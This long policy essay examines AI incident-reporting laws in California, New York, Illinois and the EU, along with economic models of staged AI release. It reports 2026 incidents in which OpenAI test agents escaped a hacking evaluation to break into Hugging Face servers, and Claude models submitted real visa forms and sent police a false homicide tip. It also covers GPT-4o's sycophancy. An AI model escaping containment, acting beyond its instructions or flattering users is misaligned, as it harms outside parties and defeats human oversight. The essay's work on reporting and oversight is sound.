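The state must review the report and can pass it to other agencies or the federal government. It will eventually include the incident in its annual figures. But unlike the EU's AI Act, neither California's law nor Illinois's lets anyone order the developer to correct, withdraw or recall the model, and New York's reporting section gives DIGIT no such power. In California and Illinois, the Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks a duty in the law, for instance by reporting late or ignoring its own framework, but the developer in this example may have done neither.

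California and Illinois both preserve existing remedies under other laws, so an Attorney General could try a consumer-protection claim, and the injured worker could sue for damages. A court might then order the company to change the product, but probably not within days. New York's RAISE Act doesn't let private plaintiffs sue over violations of the Act itself, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

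New York at least seems prepared to use its powers. On 17 November, its Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

An emergency agency can still use an early report to help people respond to harm that is already under way. If a model has helped someone make a pathogen, the agency can alert hospitals and laboratories faster than a product regulator would. But this does little to get the developer to correct the fault sooner, unless the developer acts because it knows that officials are watching.

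### Advice on carrying out the laws

The most detailed work on making SB 53 effective is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), by a group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The paper presents the law as a response to a dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting for better evidence may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and is supposed to let the government verify what they disclose.

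Their advice concerns the choices California now has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to triage information about incidents. They want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, build the capacity to test models and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The group had good access to experts, though some of them now have a stake in the subject. One member has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and one of the group's advisers has joined OpenAI.

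The Carnegie group describes SB 53 as a way to verify companies' claims, which is generous. Americans for Responsible Innovation found no verification in the law, and the statute mostly supports that reading. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, however, because the Carnegie group's recommendations would largely supply what the law lacks. California could do part of this without new legislation. SB 53 lists what the incident form must include but doesn't forbid further questions, so the Office of Emergency Services could ask developers what caused an incident and how they corrected it. Developers could refuse to answer, but many would probably cooperate.

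The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also supports the basic approach. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. This is a good argument against writing particular safety tests into a statute, since the tests could be obsolete within a year. It is less persuasive as a reason to keep the reporting duty so narrow, because a rule requiring developers to report stolen weights, whether or not anyone is injured, wouldn't go out of date when models improve.

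### Who should regulate, the states or Congress?

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that sought to take AI regulation away from the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026).

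An executive order can't repeal a state statute on its own. Congress can preempt one and a court can strike one down, but neither appears to have happened to any of these three laws. In November 2026 New York was still registering developers and preparing to enforce its law, and the Carnegie group described federal policy as still to come.

Supporters of preemption worry mainly about the cost of complying with many different laws. In testimony to the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer warned that a "patchwork" of confusing and costly state rules would hold the United States back in its competition with China. More than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country at the time. Thierer also objected that California and New York, whose markets are too big to ignore, would in effect make policy for everyone else. Many in the industry like the federal government's present approach. KQED's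 *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) found that investors and company founders in San Francisco were delighted with it in October.

The states answer that somebody has to act. When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the federal government has actively opposed state rules for frontier AI. The paper also finds signs of a consensus on safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the California, New York and Illinois laws.

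The complaint about a patchwork is much weaker against these three laws than against a thousand miscellaneous bills. The three laws have nearly identical definitions, and a developer that meets the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois can send California the same report twelve days early. Complying with all three adds a few forms, some fees and, in Illinois, an audit. Thierer's objection that two or three states shouldn't set national policy is harder to dismiss, because a frontier model is the same product in every state and voters in Ohio have no say over what California requires of it.

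All three laws allow federal rules to replace at least their incident reporting requirements, as long as the federal rules are equivalent or stricter. Americans for Responsible Innovation published its November 2025 criticism of SB 53 to argue against making it the national standard. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, developers nationwide would have 15 days to report, as in California, and Illinois would lose its audit requirement, possibly before anyone had carried out an audit.

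## The AI incidents of 2026 tested against the reporting rules

Between May and August 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic did things to other organisations that nobody had told them to do. The models were being tested or used internally at the time, and no injuries have been reported. Most reporting duties in the EU and the American states apply only when someone is injured or the product is already on sale, so the law probably didn't require the developers to report most of these incidents.

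### Three incidents and their dates

The most serious incident was a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and between 11 and 13 July agents running on those models escaped the test and got into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no evidence of tampering with the site's public models. The agents also got into a customer's application on Modal, an AI cloud platform.

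Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the breach on 16 July and had told law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates OpenAI's security alert to 19 July. OpenAI staff linked the alert to Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. But an OpenAI team had already seen an agent using the internet without permission in late May. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant, and the tests resumed.

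In the second incident, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It sent 20 incomplete visa applications, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

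In July, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The police criticised Anthropic for taking roughly two months to detect and report the incident.

| | Hugging Face break-in | Visa applications | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | One in May, 19 in August | July |
| When the developer noticed | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | Late September | Late September |
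| When the developer told the organisation affected | 21 July | 8 October | Early October |
| When the developer went public | 21 July | 9 October | 9 October |

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the real-world impact of these and similar cases as "minimal" and rated them much less severe than the hacking incidents the company had reported earlier in the year. That seems fair for visa forms that nobody processed, but a false lead in a murder case could have had worse consequences.

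### Would the developers have had to report?

Article 73 of the EU AI Act would not have required a report on any of the three incidents. It covers high-risk systems on the market and in practice won't bind providers until December 2027. Even after that date, a general-purpose model that its maker is testing would not normally be a high-risk system.

It is less clear whether Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, applies to the Hugging Face break-in. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's exemption for research and testing applied, and it may not cover the whole incident. An internal-only model carried out most of the break-in, but OpenAI says agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private data, and the exemption ends once a model is on the market. OpenAI could still argue that a break-in with no injuries isn't a "serious incident" under the Act.

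If the duty applied, the Code of Practice would have given OpenAI until 25 July to report to the AI Office, five days after it learned on 20 July that its models were involved. OpenAI did report the break-in to the EU, but this doesn't settle whether it had to, because a company may report just to be safe.

The visa applications and the false tip probably fall outside Article 55. As far as anyone has reported, they caused no serious harm and involved no break-in.

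California is the only place where an authority has said whether any of these incidents had to be reported. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53. Since nobody was hurt, only the clause on models that deceive their developer could have applied. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that this clause can determine whether a developer must report an event before any harm occurs.

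The state's view that SB 53's deception clause did not apply is defensible, but another official could have decided differently. The law exempts evaluations designed to bring out deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exemption does not clearly apply. However, getting past a control doesn't necessarily deceive the people who set it, and the law also requires evidence of a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

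New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. Because it copies California's definition, the results would probably be the same, although New York's new AI office could interpret the definition differently. If the law had been in force and the break-in had qualified, OpenAI would have had 72 hours from 20 July to report it. OpenAI disclosed it publicly well within that time.

| Rule | Hugging Face break-in | Visa applications and false tip | Basis for the answer |
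|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | No report due | No report due | Wording of the Act |
| EU, general-purpose models (Article 55 and the Code) | Disputed; if due, to the AI Office by 25 July | Probably no report due | Wording of the Act and Code; lawyers disagree about Hugging Face |
| California | No report due | No report due | The state's answer on Hugging Face; wording of the law for the others |
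| New York, if its law had been in force | Probably no report due; otherwise to the state's AI office by 23 July | No report due | Wording of the law |

California officials might have learned something about the break-in another way, since large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But a company could meet that duty without describing any particular incident.

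### Deadlines that start at discovery

A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly two days after its own alert, which would meet every deadline in these laws. The longer delay came before the alert, and the victim had already announced the break-in by the time the alert came.

Anthropic's delays were longer. The model submitted the first visa application in May, and Anthropic found it about four months later. The company then took at least eight days to tell the State Department, which would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline but might have met California's 15-day deadline. Even a report sent as soon as Anthropic found the application would have arrived after the 19 applications in August.

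Such events are hard to find, even for a company looking for them. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three cases in which Claude had got into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, and in August, while collecting records for the outside evaluator METR, the company found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic published that result on 9 September and discovered the visa applications and the police tip only later that month.

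If the deadline runs from discovery, Anthropic could have taken seven months to find the January case and still reported it on time. A duty to search test records within, say, two weeks of each test would address this delay. It would require some computing from a large developer, but Anthropic's search suggests that it is feasible.

### What governments asked for next

Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad US duty to disclose dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they determine that it is material to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October, so the rule for listed companies may soon apply to it, but an incident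 involving twenty unprocessed visa forms is unlikely to be material to its investors.

On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI) demanded that all AI companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy the harm, calling this "not optional". The demand is much broader than any of the laws and would cover all three incidents. But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement did not make clear how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties would apply.

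The task force's full statement refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories, but it doesn't cite a statute, define an incident or explain when "immediately" begins. A company that missed this deadline could reasonably question whether it had broken any law, though the government may well have other ways to press it. A few days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process, so some of these details may follow.

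Reporting rules with both a deadline and a penalty are rare elsewhere too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, found only three provisions, two of them in the EU, that state both a reporting period and a consequence for failing to report.

Three federal agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) then published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies advise companies to keep evidence, be able to shut an agent down quickly and check their containment before they restart. They also advise companies to coordinate with affected organisations, notify the government and share information publicly.

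The definitions in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) may prove more useful than its advice. A control incident, as defined there, requires "significant uninstructed actions" by an agent, and those actions must break the rules or get past the safeguards meant to keep the agent on task and under human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company.

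A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Suppose an agent finds a working password for a hospital's network during a test, and a monitor stops it before it logs in. If finding the password broke no rule of the test, the event would probably be a near miss.

All three incidents of 2026 look like control incidents under this definition, and so does the unauthorised internet use that an OpenAI team saw in late May. But a company could dispute whether an action was "significant", and the agencies leave a standard way of scoring severity to future work. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also listed information sharing and how responsibility is divided among developers, deployers and users as areas that need more work.

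Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, before any of these incidents became public. It would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovery, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours.

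If Moran's bill had been law and had covered OpenAI's models, a report on the Hugging Face incident would have been due by 27 July. Anthropic's notice to the State Department on 8 October would have been slightly late under the same deadline. The Commerce Department would set the reporting thresholds and choose the models after consulting developers and other experts, so its decisions would determine whether the bill covered a stray visa form. Like the state laws, the bill would do nothing about the months before an incident is discovered.

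In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed before its own models broke into Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, thinks California should have adopted his broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. In November, Newsom announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

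### Near misses

Whether an event is a near miss or a reportable incident sometimes depends on luck. If Philadelphia officers had acted on the false tip and injured an innocent person during an arrest, Anthropic might have had to report a loss of control to California. The model's behavior and the fault to correct would have been the same in both cases.

According to Hoefer, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends extending reporting rules to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports. Hoefer argues that near misses can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, rather than only what failed in a single accident. A collection of near misses could also help officials distinguish new kinds of failure from those that existing security practice can handle.

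Other industries have collected data on near misses for years. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives two examples. International aviation rules require investigations of near misses under a no-blame principle, and the Basel II rules for banks treat such data as an input to risk management. Both industries have a fairly settled idea of what an accident or a loss looks like. AI lacks this advantage, because nobody has yet established which odd behaviours of an AI agent tend to come before real harm.

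That seems to be a reason to start collecting data, since regulators can't learn which behaviours matter without records of the ones that came to nothing. For example, a report of the late-May warning at OpenAI would have reached an authority about six weeks before the break-in. An official who asked whether the agents could still get online might have prompted the company to look harder, but might also have filed the report away. OpenAI's own staff had the same information and missed its significance.

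### Agents and open models

A reporting duty on developers works only if they can see what their models are doing. OpenAI and Anthropic had records of all three incidents because they were running the models themselves. When someone downloads an open model and runs it on a private machine, the developer usually has no records.

In a memo responding to New York's law, Matias and Zhang of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab argue that incident reporting should cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that deploy a model. They also want the law to select systems by how much they do on their own, what tools they can use and where they operate. A computing-power threshold doesn't measure these things. A weaker model that controls a company's bank account may need closer monitoring than a stronger one that only summarises documents.

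The scale of agent use lends some support to a rule based on autonomy and tools. Hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, and half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. Meta's agent system Muse, released in September, quickly passed four million users. But such a rule would be harder to apply than one based on computing power. A customer can give a model new tools in an afternoon, so the same model could move in and out of the law's scope several times a week.

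Reports from victims and bystanders would help with models that no developer is watching. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes systems that take reports from users, victims and anyone else with knowledge of an incident. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in before OpenAI did, though it could not tell whose agents had broken in. An authority that received both Hugging Face's report and the laboratories' reports of unusual activity could have tried to match them. Instead, the public learned who was responsible only when OpenAI volunteered the information.

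### How legal exposure discourages candour

A useful incident report covers what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that these details would be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to keep the report short and vague, or to argue that the event wasn't reportable.

Anthropic's experience in October won't have encouraged anyone to be more open. It searched its records, told the agencies and published an account. The task force responded by describing the "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems and warning that it would not tolerate delayed notification. The criticism of the delay was reasonable, because the police should not have had to wait months to learn that a tip was false. But a company that had never searched its records would have had nothing to disclose and avoided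 the criticism.

Matias and Zhang make a similar complaint about New York's RAISE Act, which they think gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They suggest making reports cheaper to file and setting strong standards for documenting and limiting conflicts of interest.

A more direct remedy is to protect companies that report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving those that disclose near misses liability protection or credit for good faith from regulators. EU aviation rules already do something similar. They combine mandatory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment of the reporter, and they require identifying details to be removed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) takes this as evidence that a reporting duty and fair treatment can coexist.

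The comparison with aviation is weaker for frontier AI than it sounds. Thousands of pilots and mechanics file aviation reports, so removing names can hide who was involved. Only a few companies train frontier models, so anyone in the field could probably guess which one had lost control of an agent in a hacking test. Protecting an engineer from blame is also different from protecting a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars from the people it has harmed.

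A narrower protection would avoid much of that problem. The law could bar plaintiffs from using the report itself in court but still let them obtain the logs and question the engineers. If Hugging Face wanted to sue OpenAI, it could still prove what happened, but it could not use OpenAI's candid account to a regulator to do so. The protection could also cover only reports filed by the deadline, so that a company would lose it by waiting. For near misses, where nobody has a claim for damages, full protection has a much smaller downside and is probably worth giving.

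### More reports than an authority can read

Wider reporting would also mean more material to review. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for a closer look, but found only the same four serious incidents. It had Claude read the flagged transcripts, which would take a person more than 400 years of full-time work at five minutes each.

Most of those 9.2 million transcripts were certainly not near misses, and no law would require a company to send them all. But the figures suggest that the number of reports would depend heavily on how a near miss is defined. If one flagged transcript in a thousand counted, this search alone would have produced 9,200 reports. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. Ziosi and colleagues also expect serious incidents to become more frequent as models improve.

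*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes extending Article 73 to incidents of every type, with a common classification and near-real-time reporting. This would give researchers far better data on which failures are spreading. But the authority would need a reliable way to identify the few reports that require a same-day response, or they would get lost among the rest.

Standard forms would help. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing narrative text with broad categories in standard reports, mainly to protect privacy, but categories are also easier to count. However, a form built around known failures is poorly suited to new ones. Someone filling one in in late May might have recorded "unauthorised internet access, no external harm" and left out that the agents were exchanging messages, which turned out to be very important.

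It would probably make sense for developers to report a control incident in full within days if it affects an outsider. They could report near misses every three months as counts by category, with a written account of any they could not explain. California's regular summaries of internal risks are a rough model for this. The authority would need the power to ask for the records behind any entry, because otherwise a company could hide a bad incident in a large category.

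Authorities will probably also use AI to sort the reports, as Anthropic did with its transcripts. This is sensible, but it needs human checks. The company's first search in July also relied on AI agents, and it missed the set of transcripts that contained the January break-in.

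## How delay and exposure determine the harm done before a fix

A shorter reporting deadline and a smaller release both reduce the harm a fault does before someone fixes it, but by very different amounts. Simple arithmetic shows how large the difference can be and when a small release stops helping. Economists who have modeled the same choice more fully disagree about how fast society should adopt AI, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover that a product is harmful.

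### Counting user-days

Let D be the number of days between a faulty product's release and its correction. This delay has four parts: the time to detect the fault, the time for a report to reach an authority, the time for the authority to act, and the time to make the repair. Each person with access to the faulty product adds one user-day of exposure per day.

If a company releases the product to N users at once, the exposure before the fix is N × D. If the number of users instead grows steadily from zero to N over a period T longer than D, only N × D/T users have the product when the fix arrives. The average over the delay is half that, so the exposure is N × D²/(2T).

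Suppose a product has 100 million users and a fault that takes 60 days to detect, 15 to report and 7 for the authority to act on. If the provider hosts the product and repairs it immediately, D is 82 days. These delays are realistic. Anthropic took roughly two months to detect and report a false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police. For serious incidents with high-risk systems, the EU usually allows providers up to 15 days to report and authorities up to 7 days to act.

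| How the company releases the product | User-days before the fix | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| To everyone at once | 8.2 billion | |
| To everyone at once, with a report in 3 days instead of 15 | 7.0 billion | 15% |
| Steadily over 30 days | 6.7 billion | 18% |
| Steadily over five years | 184 million | 98% |
| To 1% of users until the fix | 82 million | 99% |

The faster report saves only 15% because it removes 12 days out of 82. Halving the detection time would save 37%.

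The 30-day rollout also does little to reduce exposure. When a rollout finishes before the fix arrives, the exposure is N × (D − T/2), so spreading a release over 30 days reduces exposure as much as fixing the fault 15 days sooner. A steady rollout has to last far longer than the delay to make much difference, and it would have to take more than eleven years to match the 1% cap.

Reporting deadlines matter most for products that spread at once. The same 12 days save 1.2 billion user-days after an instant release but only about 50 million in the five-year rollout, although the 50 million is a larger share (27%) of a much smaller total.

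### When a small release hides the fault

The 99% reduction assumes that someone would find the fault in 60 days however few people were using the product. Many faults would take longer to find with fewer users, because people notice them only after enough users have been harmed.

Suppose the fault injures one person per 100 million user-days, and nobody connects the injuries with the product until there have been 60. With 100 million users there is one injury a day, so detection takes 60 days. Another 22 people are injured during the report, the official action and the repair, for a total of 82. With 1 million users there is one injury every 100 days, so detection takes more than 16 years, but 60 people have still been injured by then. The cap prevents only the 22 later injuries, or 27% of the total, and the faster report would have prevented 12 of those without a cap.

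If detection takes k cases, about k people are harmed before the problem is detected, whatever the size of the release. A cap on users can only reduce the harm that has happened but isn't yet visible at detection, and the harm that happens between detection and repair. With n users, a harm rate of h per user-day, a latent period of L days and R days from detection to repair, the total number of people harmed is about k + h × n × (L + R).

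A cap is much more useful when harm is latent. If each injury takes a year to show, a full release injures 447 people before the fix, and the capped release injures about 64. The extra injuries happen during the year when nobody can see anything wrong.

A cap could also reduce k if it came with closer monitoring. A provider that followed up its first million users carefully might recognise the pattern after three injuries instead of 60. Seeing three injuries would still take about 300 days, which is a long time to hold back a product. Rare faults are therefore a poor reason for a small release, unless they are severe or slow to appear.

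Other faults affect nearly everybody from the first day. They produce plenty of cases at any scale, so the delay depends on whether anyone is looking for them.

### Four days of a faulty ChatGPT

The flattering version of GPT-4o had a fault of this kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout took place on 24 and 25 April 2025 and that the rollback began on 28 April and took about 24 hours. These dates are precise enough to test the arithmetic.

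On 29 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it back later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

If the rollout and the rollback each ran steadily from noon to noon, the average user had the faulty version for four days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put weekly users at 500 million, which gives 2 billion user-days. The delay was a twentieth as long as in the 82-day example, but ChatGPT had five times as many users, so the exposure was about a quarter as large.

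The true figure was lower, because weekly users don't all open the app every day and some of them used other models. OpenAI also removed much of the problem before the rollback by changing the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. Counting only up to that change gives 1.5 billion.

No authority was involved in this correction, so a legal deadline would not have made it faster. If OpenAI had waited the 22 days in the example for an authority to receive a report and respond, the exposure would have grown by 11 billion user-days.

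Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure, among other things, how often people give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and the update had added the same kind of feedback to the model's training. The trial therefore partly measured what the training had taught the model to do, which was to please people. OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery in its release process.

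A longer trial with the same measurements would probably have had the same result. OpenAI promised afterwards to test for flattery before each launch and to let expert testers' doubts block a release even when other test results are good. It also said it might add an early phase for volunteers to give direct feedback. These changes would make a small first stage more informative, which a legal limit on the number of users would not do by itself.

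### The case for slow adoption

Measuring harm in user-days assumes that all exposure is equally harmful and that a fix ends the harm. Economists have also studied harm that continues because society can no longer do without the product. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give the example of schools that may be unable to give up AI chatbots even after it becomes clear that students learn less with them.

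In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. In a disaster, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability, because misuse of a more capable technology does more harm.

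Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and one that does come takes 20 years on average to arrive. By the paper's formula, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 13% after ten years without one and 8% after twenty.

A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance that the disaster arrives now, times the chance that the sector then can't switch back, times the value of everything it would lose. Sectors with little potential for damage should therefore switch early, and dangerous ones should wait. In the example, if a disaster strikes, half of the sectors that have switched can't go back, and every sector should be using the new technology after about 40 years.

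If the new technology improves at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, the wait grows to almost 60 years. When potential damages are large, faster improvement makes them grow faster too. It also moves more of the technology's value into the distant future, so a short delay at the start loses relatively little of that value.

In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector would correct this, but the government would need to know a lot about the damage in each one. A simpler rule would leave low-damage sectors free and bar the most dangerous ones from using the technology until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman see a similar approach in the EU's high-risk categories, although the AI Act sets conditions for those uses and mostly doesn't delay them.

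The 40 and 60 years shouldn't be taken as forecasts, since the paper's inputs are, by its own account, hugely uncertain. They also refer to whole sectors taking up AI, which is much slower than replacing one version of a chatbot with the next. The model does show that waiting can be worthwhile even for a planner with no particular aversion to risk, as long as some mistakes are permanent and become apparent over time.

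### The case for learning from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions whether time alone reveals harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and examines the alternative, in which harms become apparent only through use.

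His model has two periods. AI benefits everyone who uses it but, if it turns out to be harmful, also causes damage larger than the benefit. People learn whether it is harmful only by using it, and the more people use it in the first period, the more likely any harm is to come to light before the second.

If the benefit is 1, the possible damage is 3, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first, the best share of society to start using AI depends on how likely harm seems and whether people can stop using it.

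| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, people can stop | Learning from use, people cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Everyone | Everyone | About 59% |
| 35% | No one | Everyone | About 46% |

(Some of the solutions printed in the January 2024 draft don't match its own payoff equations, so these figures come directly from the equations.)

At a 35% chance of harm, the expected damage in the first period is 1.05, slightly more than the benefit of 1. If society learned nothing from the first period, it would be best not to use AI. But if everyone uses it once, society finds out whether it is harmful. There is a 65% chance that it isn't, and everyone can then enjoy the benefit in the second period. The expected gain from that is 0.585, which outweighs the expected loss of 0.05 in the first period. With these numbers, trying AI out on everyone is worthwhile up to a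 49% chance of harm.

If people cannot stop, it is best to start at an intermediate level. A planner who was fairly confident becomes more cautious, and one who was slightly too worried to begin now starts with a large trial. If learning happens in the lab instead, there is never a reason to adopt AI earlier to learn about it. If adoption is also irreversible, a confident planner should hold back, as Acemoglu and Lensman found.

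So the disagreement is mainly about whether learning requires use, and reversibility then determines how much damage a mistake does. The same disagreement appears in the user-day arithmetic. A cap saved 99% on the assumption that the fault would surface after 60 days at any scale, which is lab learning, and 27% on the assumption that someone has to count injuries, which is learning from use. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made their assumption for simplicity, and they list learning from early adoption among the questions for future work.

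Neither assumption fits all of AI. Expert testers can find out before a model's release whether it will help someone make a pathogen, and it would be reckless to learn this from public use. But Gans points out that a laboratory may miss harms that depend on how people change their behaviour, such as the wider effects of a social media algorithm that looks harmless at first. ChatGPT's flattery seems closer to this case. Gans's argument for a quick release is strongest when the developer can withdraw the model quickly, as OpenAI could within days with that version of ChatGPT. It is much weaker for a model whose weights are public, since nobody can recall the copies.

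In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans (2024) also recommends finding ways to make AI adoption more reversible. That seems right under either assumption. For example, a hospital that keeps its old procedure in working order can reasonably try a new system sooner.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can't scale back down. The company learns both from scaling and from the passage of time. The two can also interact, because some side effects become visible only after enough time at a given scale.

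The company gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure, so it takes too many risks. It may also know more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo looked for the rule with the best worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however strong its bias is. That rule is a cap, which the regulator resets as evidence comes in to the level it would choose if it ran the company itself. The company pays no tax or penalty below the cap.

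The cap works because the company tends to go too fast. If it stays below the limit anyway, it probably has bad news or wants to be able to stop if bad news arrives. Society benefits from that caution too, so the regulator doesn't have to find out what the company knows.

This is the closest economic theory comes to an argument for staged deployment by law. But the result depends on a regulator that can work out the right level, and the paper leaves open where the limit should be and how to enforce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo also think, in hindsight, that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature, because continued scaling has taught people a lot without causing significant harm.

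### Testing, approval and liability

A legislature could also let the company decide how widely to release a system and make it pay for any harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles compared this approach with required testing and official approval in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In their model, a developer first chooses how novel to make an algorithm. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its effects on other people are harder to predict. The developer can then test it on a small group or release it to everyone.

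In this model, approval is not enough, even if the regulator also controls the testing. The regulator can block a harmful algorithm, but by then the developer has already chosen a design that is too risky, because the developer keeps the profits if the design succeeds and bears little of the harm.

Full liability solves the problem of releasing algorithms without enough testing, since the developer then pays for all the harm they cause. But a company can't pay more than it has. If its liability is capped at its revenue, it will ignore any damage beyond that and release some algorithms that it should test first. Adding compulsory testing to this limited liability comes close to the best possible result, because the company can't release an algorithm untested and the liability discourages it from selling one that fails the test.

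This conclusion rests on the very generous assumption that even the smallest test reveals all the harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) dropped that assumption in a new version of the paper, where the chance of learning anything rises with the number of people in the test. If a test of 10 million people were certain to be informative, one of 100,000 might have only a 10% chance of being so, depending on how quickly information builds up. The regulator then has to choose the size of the test by weighing what it would reveal against the harm to the people in it.

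The new version also reaches a different conclusion about liability. In its model, developers believe their products are safer than the rest of society thinks, and nobody can observe exactly what they believe. Liability won't deter a developer who expects no accidents. Guerreiro and colleagues now find that the best policy is to require a test with a limited number of users, after which the regulator either allows wider release or withdraws the product. If the uncertainty is small enough, the regulator skips the test.

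The two versions conflict less than they seem to. In the 2023 version, approval fails because developers choose designs that are too risky. That can't happen in the 2026 version's main model, which starts with an existing algorithm. A law would have to deal with the problems in both versions, and would probably need liability as well as approval.

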